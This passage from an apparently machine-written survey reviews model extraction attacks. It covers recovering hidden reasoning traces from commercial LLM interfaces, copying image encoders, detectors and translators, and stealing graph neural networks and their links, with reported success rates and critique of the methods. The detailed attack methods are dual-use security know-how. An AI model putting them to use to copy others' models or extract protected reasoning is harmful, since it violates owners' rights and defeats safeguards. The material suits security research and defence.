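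Anthropic says its defences are classifiers that look for distillation patterns, tools for spotting coordinated accounts, stricter verification, sharing evidence with other companies, and changes to the model that make its outputs less useful for training. It gives no success rates for them.

In 2026, researchers found that they could recover hidden reasoning through the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same attacks stopped working after the researchers notified the companies. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of November 2026, reports that in internal tests, attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens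 AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. If July's 16,000 requests had succeeded at the first pair of rates, they would have yielded 8,640 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. The tests were demanding because they used automated attackers that adapt to the model's responses, but real attackers may find routes that OpenAI's didn't. The company also reports acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but this figure doesn't show how many attackers it missed.

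The same post describes an experiment on whether exact traces are worth protecting. OpenAI trained two copies of a substitute model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that ordinary customers see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better after the initial fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest computing budget tested, and the copy trained on summaries did better at smaller budgets.

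OpenAI takes this to suggest that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack abilities. That may be right for attackers who can afford a lot of computing, who are also the most worrying. But OpenAI agrees with Javaheri and colleagues that further training removes much of the advantage of exact traces. The success rates of 0.2% and 0.9% also cover only attempts to get exact traces, which attackers don't need if they train on ordinary answers and summaries.

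## Extraction of image models

Unlike text, an image consists of thousands of numbers that an attacker can change by tiny amounts. Even a slight change can alter the target model's output, which lets attackers estimate gradients and look for points where the output's slope changes abruptly. Attackers can also easily find images to use as queries, since the internet has photographs of most things.

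Most attacks on image models so far have targeted classifiers. Zhao and colleagues group attacks on detectors, image translators and image generators as "task-specific". These models differ from classifiers mainly in what they return, and so in what the attacker can learn from one query.

| Target | Answer to one query | Numbers in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with ten classes | A hard label or a probability vector | 1 to 10 |
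| Image encoder (ResNet-18) | A feature vector | 512 |
| Object detector | A box, a category and a confidence score for each object | 6 per object |
| Image-to-image model | A 256 × 256 colour picture | 196,608 |
| Text-to-image generator | A picture that varies from one request to the next | 196,608 at the same size |

### Encoders that return feature vectors

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that describes its contents. Customers use the embeddings for their own tasks. For example, to sort photographs of birds, a customer can get embeddings for a few hundred labelled photographs and train a single linear layer on them. Owners often train encoders without labels by contrastive learning, in which two altered versions of one picture should get similar embeddings and different pictures should get dissimilar ones. This can take a lot of computing.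 SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, was developed using 128 cores on Google's specialised chips.

In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) copied ResNet-18 encoders trained with four contrastive methods. To evaluate each copy, they trained one linear layer on the target encoder and another on the copy for the same downstream task, then compared the two classifiers.

An embedding contains more information than a label because it describes the picture and not just its class. A classifier might label a photograph of a house number "truck", which reveals almost nothing about trucks, but the embedding still records the edges, colours and shapes the encoder detected. When Sha and colleagues queried a SimCLR encoder with CIFAR-10 images, a copy trained on the embeddings reached 78.5% fidelity, while a copy trained on the labels from a classifier built on that encoder reached 71.2%.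 With photographs of house numbers as queries, the figures were 50.7% and 19.2%.

These copies learned by matching, which means minimising the squared distance between the substitute's embedding and the target's. Because matching treats each image separately, it can miss serious errors. Suppose the target gives two pictures the embeddings (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). A substitute that returns (1, 0) for both has a squared distance of 0.01 on each, but no classifier using its embeddings could tell the two pictures apart.

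Sha and colleagues' attack, Cont-Steal, uses a contrastive loss instead. The attacker makes two altered versions of each image and sends one to the target and the other to the substitute. The loss for an image is

−ln [ e^(*a*/τ) / (e^(*a*/τ) + Σ e^(*b*/τ)) ],

where *a* is the similarity between the two models' embeddings of that image, and each *b* is the similarity between the substitute's embedding and that of another image, from either model. τ is a constant. With only two images in the batch, τ = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9, the loss is 0.85 if both values of *b* are 0.7 and 0.34 if they are 0.1. The substitute therefore has to keep different pictures apart as well as match the target.

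The table gives fidelity on CIFAR-10, in percent, for four ways of training the substitute. StolenEncoder, by Liu and colleagues, adds altered images to the matching loss. InfoNCE is a standard contrastive loss that Dziedzic and colleagues used for extraction.

| Training method | Queries from CIFAR-10 | Queries from STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 78.5 | 49.9 |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1 | 76.6 |
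| InfoNCE | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5 | 82.9 |

Most of the gain comes from methods that Cont-Steal shares with competing attacks, and its own refinements add about two points. STL-10 is also more similar to the target's training data than Sha and colleagues suggest, since nine of its ten classes appear in CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning works without a target, so part of the copy's quality may come from the attacker's own images. Training a substitute on the same images without any queries would show how much.

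Sha and colleagues estimate that Cont-Steal costs $11.83, compared with $58.68 for training the encoder from scratch. About $10 of the $11.83 is for queries at $1 per 1,000, which implies 10,000 queries. But in their algorithm, the attacker sends the target newly altered versions of the images in every pass through the data. Over 100 passes, as in some of their results, 10,000 images would take a million queries and cost $1,000. The lower price holds only if the attacker saves one output per image and reuses it. Even the higher price could be worth paying to copy an encoder that cost far more than $58.68 to train.

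A model's owner can't hide the embedding, because it is the product. Rounding it barely affected the attack. Adding strong noise lowered the copy's accuracy from 72.9% to 41.0%, but it also lowered the target's from 73.4% to 9.8%. Sha and colleagues also tried a watermark that made the target misclassify pictures with a hidden pattern 99.8% of the time. The copy misclassified them 13.0% of the time, close to the 9.5% for a model without the watermark, so the owner couldn't have used the watermark to prove theft.

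### Detectors that return boxes and labels

An object detector locates and labels the objects in a picture, so a substitute must learn to do both. *Imitated Detectors* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses only a few real pictures. A text-to-image model generates objects, which are then assembled into training images. *MEAOD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the generated objects may be of poor quality and that the images lack backgrounds. Its own attack assumes that the attacker has plenty of related photographs.

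An object detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes but returns only the best ones. The attacker therefore can't compare the raw outputs of the target and the substitute, and has to treat the returned boxes as if a person had drawn them. The target's mistakes then become errors in the training data. To reduce these errors, Li and colleagues discard boxes with low confidence, using a separate threshold for each category. To find objects that the target missed, they run the substitute on the same picture at several sizes and add to the training data any object that it finds in the same place each time.

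Choosing queries is also harder, since the substitute may be sure of an object's category but not of its position, or the reverse. Li and colleagues calculate an uncertainty for each and multiply them:

- For the category, they subtract the gap between the two highest probabilities from 1, square the result and multiply by the substitute's confidence that there is an object at all. With car 0.5, truck 0.4 and a confidence of 0.8, this gives 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65.
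- For the position, they compare the substitute's best box with its other boxes for the same object. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one of them 50 pixels to the right of the other, share a third of the area that they cover together, so the uncertainty is 0.67.

The object's score is 0.65 × 0.67 = 0.43, and the attacker queries the pictures with the highest totals. Multiplying means that the attacker would rarely ask about objects that the substitute recognises but can't locate. For example, if the substitute gave car 0.95 and truck 0.02, the score would be 0.003 however badly it had placed the box.

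Li and colleagues used 6,000 queries on pictures chosen this way and 4,000 on pictures from web searches for rare categories. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, which measures how well it finds objects without false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. All the copies are YOLOv5 detectors. COCO contains everyday scenes, and nuImages contains street scenes for self-driving cars.

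| Target | COCO: target | COCO: copy | nuImages: target | nuImages: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.641 | 0.457 | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| YOLOv7 | 0.697 | 0.454 | 0.794 | 0.576 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.653 | 0.424 | 0.742 | 0.552 |
| Fast R-CNN | 0.554 | 0.447 | 0.615 | 0.523 |

The paper's main result is that the copies reach over 70% of their targets' performance, but this percentage mostly reflects how good the target is. On COCO, the copy of Fast R-CNN reaches 81% of its target's performance and the copy of YOLOv7 only 65%, although the two copies score almost the same. The attacker's images and budget seem to limit the copy more than the choice of target does. With 25,000 queries, the best copies reached about 86%.

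With a YOLOv5 target on COCO, choosing queries at random gave 62%, and the full method gave 71%. Adding web images to uncertainty-based selection helped on nuImages, but on COCO it made no difference until the researchers also corrected the target's outputs. Adding them to random selection slightly lowered the score on both data sets.

### Image-to-image models and their paired examples

Image-to-image models return a changed version of the picture they receive, for example a selfie redrawn as an anime character. To train one that turns photographs into Monet paintings, the owner would ideally pair each photograph with Monet's painting of exactly that view. No such collection exists, so owners use methods that learn from a set of photographs and a separate set of paintings. This is much harder, because the training data doesn't include the right output for any photograph.

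Unlike the owner, the attacker has complete training pairs, because each answer is the target's painting of a known photograph and gives a desired value for every pixel. In *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021) could therefore train their substitutes with Pix2Pix, a simpler method that needs pairs, without seeing the owner's paintings or anime faces. They didn't attack the commercial anime service because of its terms of use, but rebuilt its model from the published data and architecture.

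The copies are hard to score because a photograph has no correct Monet version to compare them with. For the two style tasks, Szyller and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard image network extracts from two sets of images. A lower distance means the sets are more alike. An attacker can calculate only the last column of the table, because the other two require the owner's style images.

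| Task and test photographs | Target against real style | Copy against real style | Copy against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, owner's test set | 58.05 | 61.62 | 42.86 |
| Monet, other landscapes | 49.59 | 53.99 | 15.38 |
| Anime, owner's test set | 69.02 | 108.68 | 106.63 |
| Anime, other faces | 56.06 | 69.42 | 19.67 |

The Monet copy is close to its target on both sets. The anime copy is much worse on the owner's test selfies. The measure is unreliable there because that set has only 100 pictures, but the attacker had also trained on celebrity portraits, which probably look more like the faces in the other set than like selfies.

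Szyller and colleagues also asked 125 people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched the style. The anime models scored almost the same, with 3.11 for the target and 3.08 for the copy. For Monet, the target scored 3.20 and the copy 2.91, a statistically significant difference. The researchers still call the Monet models equivalent because the gap falls within their chosen margin of about half a point. Ratings of about 3 suggest that people found neither target very convincing, so matching them was a modest achievement.

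Their third task, enlarging small pictures fourfold, is less informative about theft. Training pairs for this task usually come from shrinking sharp pictures, and the researchers took their attack data from a public collection of 2,650 sharp pictures. An attacker with such a collection can train on the originals without using the target model.

The number of queries needed depended on the style. The Monet copy stopped improving after about 10,500 photographs and the anime copy after about 81,000. Flipping or slightly rotating the pictures during training improved copies made from fewer queries, without querying the target again. Zhao and colleagues cite an attack on image translation that uses a single query. One query could plausibly be enough to copy a filter that treats every part of a picture the same way, because a 256 × 256 picture contains 1,024 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, each paired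 with its output.

*Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* (2024) covers attacks that use images from outside the target model's domain. This mismatch was probably the weakness of the anime copy. The paper also discusses attacks on real services, but the researchers withheld the code for those attacks.

### Generators and models that combine images and text

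A text-to-image generator is harder to copy than an image translator because it starts from random noise that the customer usually doesn't see. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so the attacker can't expect a substitute to match the original's output pixel by pixel. In 2021, Hu and Pang attacked an older kind of generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture without a prompt. According to Szyller and colleagues, that attack doesn't carry over to image translation.

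Some recent attacks try to recover a prompt rather than copy the model. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) is about recovering the prompt used to generate an image, which can be valuable if someone worked hard on the wording. An attacker who has the prompt can request similar images from the same model but doesn't have the model. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks on text-to-image models as extracting the mapping from prompts to images, which fits copying a model better than prompt stealing.

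The Monet experiment is the best evidence that an attacker can copy a style from outputs alone. An attacker should be able to do the same with a text-to-image service by taking a public generator and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the service's pictures. The public generator can already make pictures, so the adapter would have to learn only the style. Copying a generator's general abilities, such as following complicated prompts, would probably take far more pictures. Language models trained on ChatGPT's answers likewise learned its style much more easily than its knowledge.

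Sha and colleagues tested extraction on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for captions and gives matching pairs similar embeddings. They copied only the image encoder. On CIFAR-10, the copies' fidelity was 88.9% when the queries were CIFAR-10 images, 89.3% when they were pictures of house numbers and 59.8% when they were small grey pictures of clothing. Copies trained only to match the encoder's embeddings reached 81.5%, 57.8% and 46.5%. The test used a new linear layer for ten simple classes, so it doesn't show whether the copied embeddings still align with CLIP's caption embeddings, and that alignment is the main reason to use CLIP.

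For chatbots that accept images, the public evidence of extraction consists mostly of accusations, such as Anthropic's claim that Moonshot targeted Claude's vision abilities. Zhao and colleagues list vision-language models among the architectures exposed to extraction, but they support this with a work that they cite elsewhere for graph neural networks.

### What classifier results predict

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues write that research on targets other than image classifiers is scattered and too immature to support general conclusions about evaluation. They still expect their recommendations to apply to those targets.

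Some findings seem to apply across types of image model. The substitute's architecture made little difference for encoders. Copies of a ResNet-18 reached 84.0% accuracy when the substitute was a ResNet-50, 83.9% when it was a ResNet-18 and 81.1% when it was a compact MobileNetV2. Li and colleagues also conclude that, for detectors, good query images matter more than knowing the architecture.

Querying with unrelated photographs also works against encoders, which return an embedding for any picture, but not against detectors. A detector returns no boxes when it finds none of its objects, so the attacker learns very little from the query. Detectors have this protection by default, but classifiers have it only if their owners add it.

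Results on classifiers are also a poor guide to which errors a copy will share with its target. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al.) found that copied classifiers do not reproduce most of the target's mistakes. A copied detector may diverge even more, because the attacker corrects the target's answers before training. In style transfer, no answer is strictly right or wrong. The substitute learns from every pixel, so it can copy a quirk of the target, such as drawing all eyes too large, as easily as anything else.

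## Extraction of graph models

A graph consists of nodes joined by links, such as the users of a social network and their friendships, or scientific papers and their citations. Each node has features, such as a user's age or the words in a paper. To classify a node, a graph neural network combines the node's features with those of the nodes around it, whereas an image classifier labels each photograph separately.

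### How a node gets its answer

Each layer of the network averages a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by weights, adds a bias, and applies a function such as ReLU. Suppose a node has a single feature with value 1, and two neighbours with value 4 each. The average is 3. With a weight of 2 and a bias of −5, the result is 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Without its links, the node would have an average of 1 and a result of −3, which ReLU turns into 0.

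A graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most common designs, computes the answers for all nodes at once. With two layers, the formula is

answers = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â · *X* · *W*₀) · *W*₁).

*X* has one row of features per node, *W*₀ and *W*₁ are the weights, and Â is a table of the strength of every link. A link between a node with three neighbours and one with eight has a strength of 1/√(4 × 9) = 1/6, because each node also counts as its own neighbour.

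Each layer of a graph neural network lets a node's output depend on nodes one step further away. If a node has ten neighbours and each of them has ten others, 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 nodes influence its output in a two-layer network.

### Why graphs are hard to query

When two nodes share many neighbours, the model computes their answers from much of the same data, so the second answer may add little to the first. The attacker also needs the features of up to 111 nodes to make full use of one answer.

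The attacker may not know the links, either. In the example above, an attacker who sees only the node's own feature would record an output of 1 for an input of 1, even though the network outputs 0 for an isolated node with that feature. A substitute trained on such records would learn a rule that the target doesn't follow.

Adding a node to query it changes the graph, so answers the attacker collected earlier may be out of date. If an attacker joins a social network and befriends ten users, the new account can affect the answers for those ten and, in a two-layer graph neural network, for their friends. If each of the ten has ten other friends, that is up to 110 users. *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks* (DeFazio and Ramesh, 2019) describes an attack that uses such changes. The attacker has part of the target's graph, repeatedly makes small changes to it, and has the target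 label the nodes of each version. The substitute trained on these versions agreed with the target about 80% of the time.

### Fixed graphs and new graphs

Some graph models, called transductive, work on one fixed graph. They learn from all its nodes, labelled and unlabelled, and then predict the missing labels. A user queries such a model by choosing a node already in the graph, and the owner's stored features and links determine the answer.

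The number of possible queries is therefore limited. Cora, a citation network widely used for tests, has 2,708 papers. An attacker who could query all of them would have a table of answers that matches the target perfectly on that graph, without training anything. Extraction is worthwhile only if the attacker can query only some of the nodes and wants answers for the rest. Even the full set of answers doesn't determine the weights. A GCN for Cora with 16 hidden units has 23,040 weights (1,433 features × 16, plus 16 × 7 classes), while 2,708 probability vectors over seven classes contain only 16,248 independent numbers.

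Inductive models accept new nodes or whole new graphs. A query consists of a node and its neighborhood, and the attacker supplies the features and links of every node in it. The attacker can send as many different queries as the query budget allows without changing the owner's graph. Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, consider this setting more realistic than that of earlier attacks, which assumed that the attacker's nodes had been part of the target's training graph.

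### What the attacker knows about the graph

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, attacked two-layer GCNs that were tied to a fixed graph and returned only labels. They distinguish seven cases by whether the attacker knows some nodes' features, the links, or a similar graph, such as another community in the same network. The table gives fidelity in percent on three citation networks.

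| What the attacker knows | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and links | 89.6 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| Features | 82.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| Links | 80.9 | 60.2 | 72.8 |
| Similar graph | 79.0 | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| Similar graph, features and links | 79.0 | 73.6 | 83.7 |
| Similar graph and features | 80.7 | 72.7 | 81.8 |
| Similar graph and links | 79.1 | 73.1 | 81.3 |
| Features, with a substitute that ignores links | 59.0 | 63.2 | 76.1 |

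In the rows without a similar graph, the target model was trained on the whole network and the attacker held about 25% of its nodes. In the other rows, the owner and the attacker each had part of the network, and the attacker held at most about 10% of the target's nodes. The two groups aren't directly comparable, which is why an attacker with all three kinds of knowledge can do worse than one with two. The paper's abstract claims agreement on 84% to 89% of inputs, but only the first row reaches that level.

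An attacker who knows the features and links of some nodes still lacks the features of their neighbours. Wu and colleagues estimate these from the known nodes, assuming that neighbours tend to be alike. Each known node contributes its features divided by its number of links. Suppose an unknown node has two known neighbours, one with value 4 and two links, the other with value 6 and three links. Both contribute 2, so their average is 2. If known nodes two steps away contribute 1 on average and the attacker gives them a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Filling in the immediate neighbours this way raised fidelity by 1.1 to 3.2 points. Also filling in nodes two steps away did slightly worse than filling in the immediate neighbours alone.

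An attacker who knows only the nodes' features has to construct the links between them. Wu and colleagues searched for the links that make the known nodes easiest to classify, which raised fidelity on Cora from 59.0% to 82.5%.

An attacker who knows only the graph's links replaces each node's features with a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the node's own position. A substitute model trained this way can classify only the nodes of that graph. On Citeseer and Pubmed, it did worse than a substitute that used features and ignored links.

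In the similar-graph row, as Shen and colleagues point out, the attacker never queries the target and only trains a model on the similar graph and its labels. The 71% to 82% fidelity is therefore the agreement between two models that learned the same task separately. Adding answers from the target raised fidelity by at most 2.2 points. The separately trained model's accuracy was also within a point of the target's on all three networks, so someone with such a graph would have no reason to extract the target model.

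### Rebuilding missing links

Shen and colleagues attacked three designs that accept new graphs: GraphSAGE, which can average over neighbours as in the example above, GAT, which learns how much weight each neighbour deserves, and GIN, which adds the neighbours up. The owner trained on 20% of each data set's nodes, the attacker queried another 30%, and the rest served as test data. If the attacker has no links, the attack begins by making some:

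1. Link each node to the 24 others with the most similar features.
2. Revise the links repeatedly, using a method called IDGL, so that a small graph network classifies the nodes well. A penalty keeps the graph from becoming too dense or falling apart.
3. Send the nodes with their new links to the target and record the answers.
4. Train a graph network to return the same numbers as the target.
5. Keep that network fixed and train a small classifier on top of it to turn the numbers into classes.

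The first two steps need no queries. Links chosen at random gave a substitute with 41.1% accuracy on Citeseer, linking similar nodes gave 73.7%, and the revised links gave 87.9%.

The target could return a probability vector, an embedding of up to 256 numbers, or a t-SNE projection, which reduces each node's embedding to two coordinates for plotting. The table gives fidelity in percent when both target and substitute were GraphSAGE networks.

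| Data set (classes) | Map, real links | Probabilities, real links | Embedding, real links | Map, rebuilt links | Probabilities, rebuilt links | Embedding, rebuilt links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (3) | 93.6 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Pubmed (3) | 88.8 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| DBLP (4) | 74.8 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 76.1 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| Coauthor (5) | 84.4 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 | 96.5 |
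| Citeseer (6) | 70.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 71.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Amazon (8) | 74.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 74.3 | 93.1 | 95.4 |

Embeddings were only slightly more useful than probabilities, and slightly less useful on Coauthor. The map was nearly as useful with three classes but much less useful with more, probably because two coordinates cannot easily separate many classes. Even so, a picture that a service offers for convenience can reveal much of a model's behaviour. Adding random noise to the embeddings did little to protect a target trained on ACM.

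Rebuilt links gave higher fidelity than the real ones in 13 of the 18 comparisons, though never by more than two points. Shen and colleagues suggest that real graphs contain errors and gaps, whereas IDGL chooses links that suit the task.

These results look stronger than they are because Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker already has class labels for its nodes, which steps 2 and 5 use. Such an attacker has labels for 30% of the data, more than the 20% the owner trained on, and could train a respectable model without the target. On Amazon, one copy of a GIN network was more accurate than its target (89.0% against 85.6%).

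To show that queries help, Shen and colleagues compare their attack on Pubmed with Wu and colleagues' similar-graph attack, which sends no queries. Shen and colleagues' attack reached a fidelity of 89.8% to 92.4%, depending on the target, while the similar-graph attack reached 81.8%. But Shen and colleagues' targets classified more than 90% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 80.6% for Wu and colleagues' target, and it is easier to agree with a model that makes fewer mistakes. A substitute trained on the attacker's own labels alone would be a better comparison.

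*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) extends the attack to services that return explanations with their predictions. The attacker trains the substitute to match both, much as attackers on image models match published gradients.

### Extraction without real graphs

*Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has no access to node features, links or a similar graph. Its attack, StealGNN, extends the method of training a generator against a substitute model to graphs. StealGNN needs only hard labels and also works on models that predict whether two nodes are linked.

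The generator turns random numbers into a table of node features. A second component then adds links in one of two ways. It can link every pair of nodes whose features are similar enough, which requires no further training. Or it can learn a number for every possible link, which means 250,000 numbers for a graph of 500 nodes. To train these numbers, the attacker sets some of the features to zero and has a graph network restore them from the neighbours' features, which strengthens the links that help restore them.

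Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways to train the generator:

- Type I estimates the target's gradient from small random changes to the graph.
- Type II uses only the substitute's gradient, as DFMS-HL does for images.
- Type III trains two substitutes and rewards the generator for graphs on which they disagree. If two substitutes give different answers for a node, at least one of them differs from the target and can learn from its label.

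The gradient estimate in Type I is very rough. Zhuang and colleagues use two random directions, which they found accurate enough, but for 500 nodes with 500 features each, the estimate would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.003 with the true gradient. They also smooth the target's hard labels, which doesn't help if a small change leaves the labels the same. A small change to every node in a graph is more likely to flip at least one label than a small change to a single image, because a graph has many nodes.

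The budget of 100 queries isn't comparable with those of attacks on image classifiers. Each query is a whole graph, so 100 queries on 500-node graphs would return 50,000 labels. Each query also covers two training steps for the generator and five for the substitute, so the target may have to label several graphs per query.

*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compares twelve attacks under the same conditions, and its results support the claim that attackers can do without real graphs. On most of its data sets, data-free attacks were competitive with attacks that used real data. On three additional graphs, which were larger or had links between unlike nodes, they typically came within five points of the best. One variant did badly on product graphs with many links per node. Data-free attacks probably need generated graphs that produce answers from every class, which should be easier with seven classes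 than with forty.

### Getting more from few queries

An attacker may be able to query only a few nodes. On Pubmed, Shen and colleagues raised the number of queried nodes from about 590 (3% of the data set) to about 5,300 (27%). This increased the accuracy of a copied GraphSAGE network only from 83.9% to 87.0%. Since a few hundred nodes were nearly enough, which nodes the attacker queries should matter mainly when there are fewer than that.

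*CEGA* (2025) chooses the nodes in rounds. It measures how uncertain the substitute is about each remaining node from the substitute's predictions over the course of training. For example, a paper that the substitute has labelled biology, then physics, then biology again would be a better query than one it has labelled physics every time. The method assumes a fixed graph. *CEGA* reports better results than earlier attacks, and suggests also using the links to choose nodes in the early rounds, when few answers are available.

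In GraphIP-Bench, CEGA reached high fidelity on the three additional graphs, but so did simpler attacks. Their labels, MEA0, MEA3 and MEA5, suggest that these are Wu and colleagues' attacks that use, respectively, features and links, a similar graph, and a similar graph plus features. If so, one of these strong attacks sends no queries. In the benchmark, removing either the features or the links hardly affected the strongest attacks that use real data. In Wu and colleagues' results, by contrast, the attacker without features did far worse on Citeseer.

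Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, use contrastive learning on altered versions of the same graph, as attackers on image encoders do with pictures, to get more training signal from each answer. They report higher fidelity than the earlier attack on every data set, with fewer queries. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), the attacker first obtains the model's backbone, the layers that produce the embeddings, without querying the target, much like starting from a pre-trained image network. The attacker then uses all the permitted queries on the most informative nodes. Podhajski and colleagues report that in tests on eight data sets this works under a very strict query limit, even when the owner uses a defence against extraction.

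### Stealing the links

An attacker who lacks the links can sometimes recover them from the target's answers. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) shows how to infer whether two nodes in the target's training graph are linked. Linked nodes contribute to each other's averages, so the target tends to give similar answers for them. If it returns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for one user, (0.68, 0.22, 0.10) for another and (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) for a third, the attacker's best guess is that the first two are friends.

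He and colleagues describe eight attacks, which differ in what the attacker already knows, and test them on eight data sets. The AUC, the probability that a linked pair gets a higher score than an unlinked one, was above 0.95 in several cases. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) adds ten attacks on models that accept new graphs. Some of them use only the model's output probabilities, and they find links that ordinary prediction from features and graph structure would miss.

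A high AUC doesn't guarantee an accurate graph, because most pairs of nodes have no link. Cora has 5,429 links among about 3.67 million possible pairs, or one in 675. An attack that found 90% of the links and wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs would return about 4,900 real links and 183,000 false ones. The attacker would have to keep only the highest-scoring pairs and accept a partial graph.

Link stealing recovers the owner's private data, so whether it counts as model extraction depends on the definition. Wu and colleagues mention it as a way to get the links their attacks need. In their experiments, knowing the real links as well as the features raised fidelity by 7.1 points on Cora, 9.4 on Citeseer and 3.3 on Pubmed. Stolen links with errors would presumably add less. An attacker needs stolen links less against a model that accepts new graphs, since links rebuilt from features did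 about as well as real ones.

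## How well the five classes separate the attacks

The five classes do not fully separate the attacks, since Zhao and colleagues list several attacks in two, three or four classes. The table gives the headings under which they mention five attacks.

| Attack | Query-based | Data-driven | Gradient-based | Other data modalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | Substitute training | Related data; unrelated data | | Images |
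| MAZE | Substitute training | Data-free | Gradient estimation | Images |
| MEGEX | Explanations | Data-free | | |
| Krishna and colleagues' attack on BERT | Substitute training | Related data | | Text |
| D-DAE | | | Gradient theft; gradient estimation | |

Krishna and colleagues' attack is listed with the attacks that use related data, even though it worked with random words as queries. None of the works that Zhao and colleagues cite for side-channel attacks reappears in another class, so the table has no column for that class.

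### Queries and data

Zhao and colleagues define query-based attacks as those that systematically query a target to learn about its behaviour, parameters or architecture, and data-driven attacks as those that systematically query a target with selected or generated data to reconstruct its behaviour. By these definitions, every data-driven attack is also query-based. For example, sending bird photographs to a classifier and training a substitute on its answers fits both definitions.

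They also write that attackers turn to data-driven methods when access to the interface is restricted, but these methods need the interface too. The claim makes more sense if "restricted" means that the interface gives less informative answers, since an attacker who gets only labels needs many more inputs.

### Gradients that the target never supplied

Two attacks that Zhao and colleagues list under direct gradient theft, Marich and D-DAE, don't need the target's gradients. They describe Marich as extending the idea that gradients shared during training reveal a model. The attack that Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, describe involves no shared training. The attacker labels some random inputs from a public data set with the target, trains a substitute on them, and then repeats four steps:

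1. Find the remaining inputs about which the substitute is most uncertain.
2. Calculate how the substitute's uncertainty would change if each of these inputs changed, group the inputs by these gradients, and keep a varied subset.
3. From this subset, choose the inputs closest to earlier queries on which the substitute still disagrees with the target.
4. Send them to the target, record the labels, and train the substitute further.

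The gradients in step 2 are the substitute's, as in the early attack by Papernot and colleagues. Karmakar and Basu assume that the target returns only labels, and note that public interfaces rarely offer gradients. With 8,429 ImageNet photographs, Marich's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 56.11% accuracy, against the target's 91.82%. With 1,070 queries, its copy of a BERT news classifier reached 87.01%, against 98.65%. Marich is therefore a query-based attack with unrelated or loosely related data.

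D-DAE is for targets that distort their answers as a defence. One part infers the owner's defence from the differences between distorted and undistorted answers, and another tries to undo the distortion. An attacker can add both parts to an ordinary extraction attack. That attack might estimate gradients, but D-DAE itself works on the target's answers.

Zhao and colleagues class the attack by Milli and colleagues as query-based, although it receives exact gradients from the target in the form of explanations. They list MAZE, which receives only probabilities, under gradient-based attacks. An owner who relied on these categories might expect to stop MAZE and Marich by keeping gradients private, which would have no effect on either. Returning only predicted labels would hinder MAZE but not Marich, which already works with labels.

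### Four questions instead of one

The classes overlap because they are defined by different criteria. Side-channel attacks and attacks on shared gradients are defined by the channel through which the attacker learns about the model, data-driven attacks by the inputs, and the fifth class by the kind of model.

The formulas in the survey differ in the same way. Those for data-driven attacks all compare the two models' outputs and differ only in their inputs. Those for side-channel attacks compare traces instead, and the one for shared gradients compares the two models' gradients. The formula for software side channels also shows that a channel doesn't determine what the attacker gets. Timing and memory access depend mostly on the architecture, so an untrained network with the right layers could match the target's traces almost perfectly and still give useless answers.

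The table below classifies the attacks separately by channel, data, modality (the type of input the model takes) and objective. "Any" means the attack doesn't depend on what the inputs show.

| Attack | Channel | Data | Modality | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving equations for a logistic regression | Answers | Any | Tables | Parameters |
| Recovering a language model's last layer | Answers | Any | Text | Parameters |
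| Cache Telepathy on VGG-16 | Processor cache | Any | Images | Architecture |
| Knockoff Nets on the bird classifier, with OpenImages | Answers | Unrelated | Images | Substitute |
| MAZE | Answers | Artificial | Images | Substitute |
| Craft-ME | Shared gradients | Artificial | Images | Substitute |
| Krishna and colleagues' attack on BERT | Answers | Artificial | Text | Substitute |
| Shen and colleagues' attack on GraphSAGE | Answers | Related | Graphs | Substitute |

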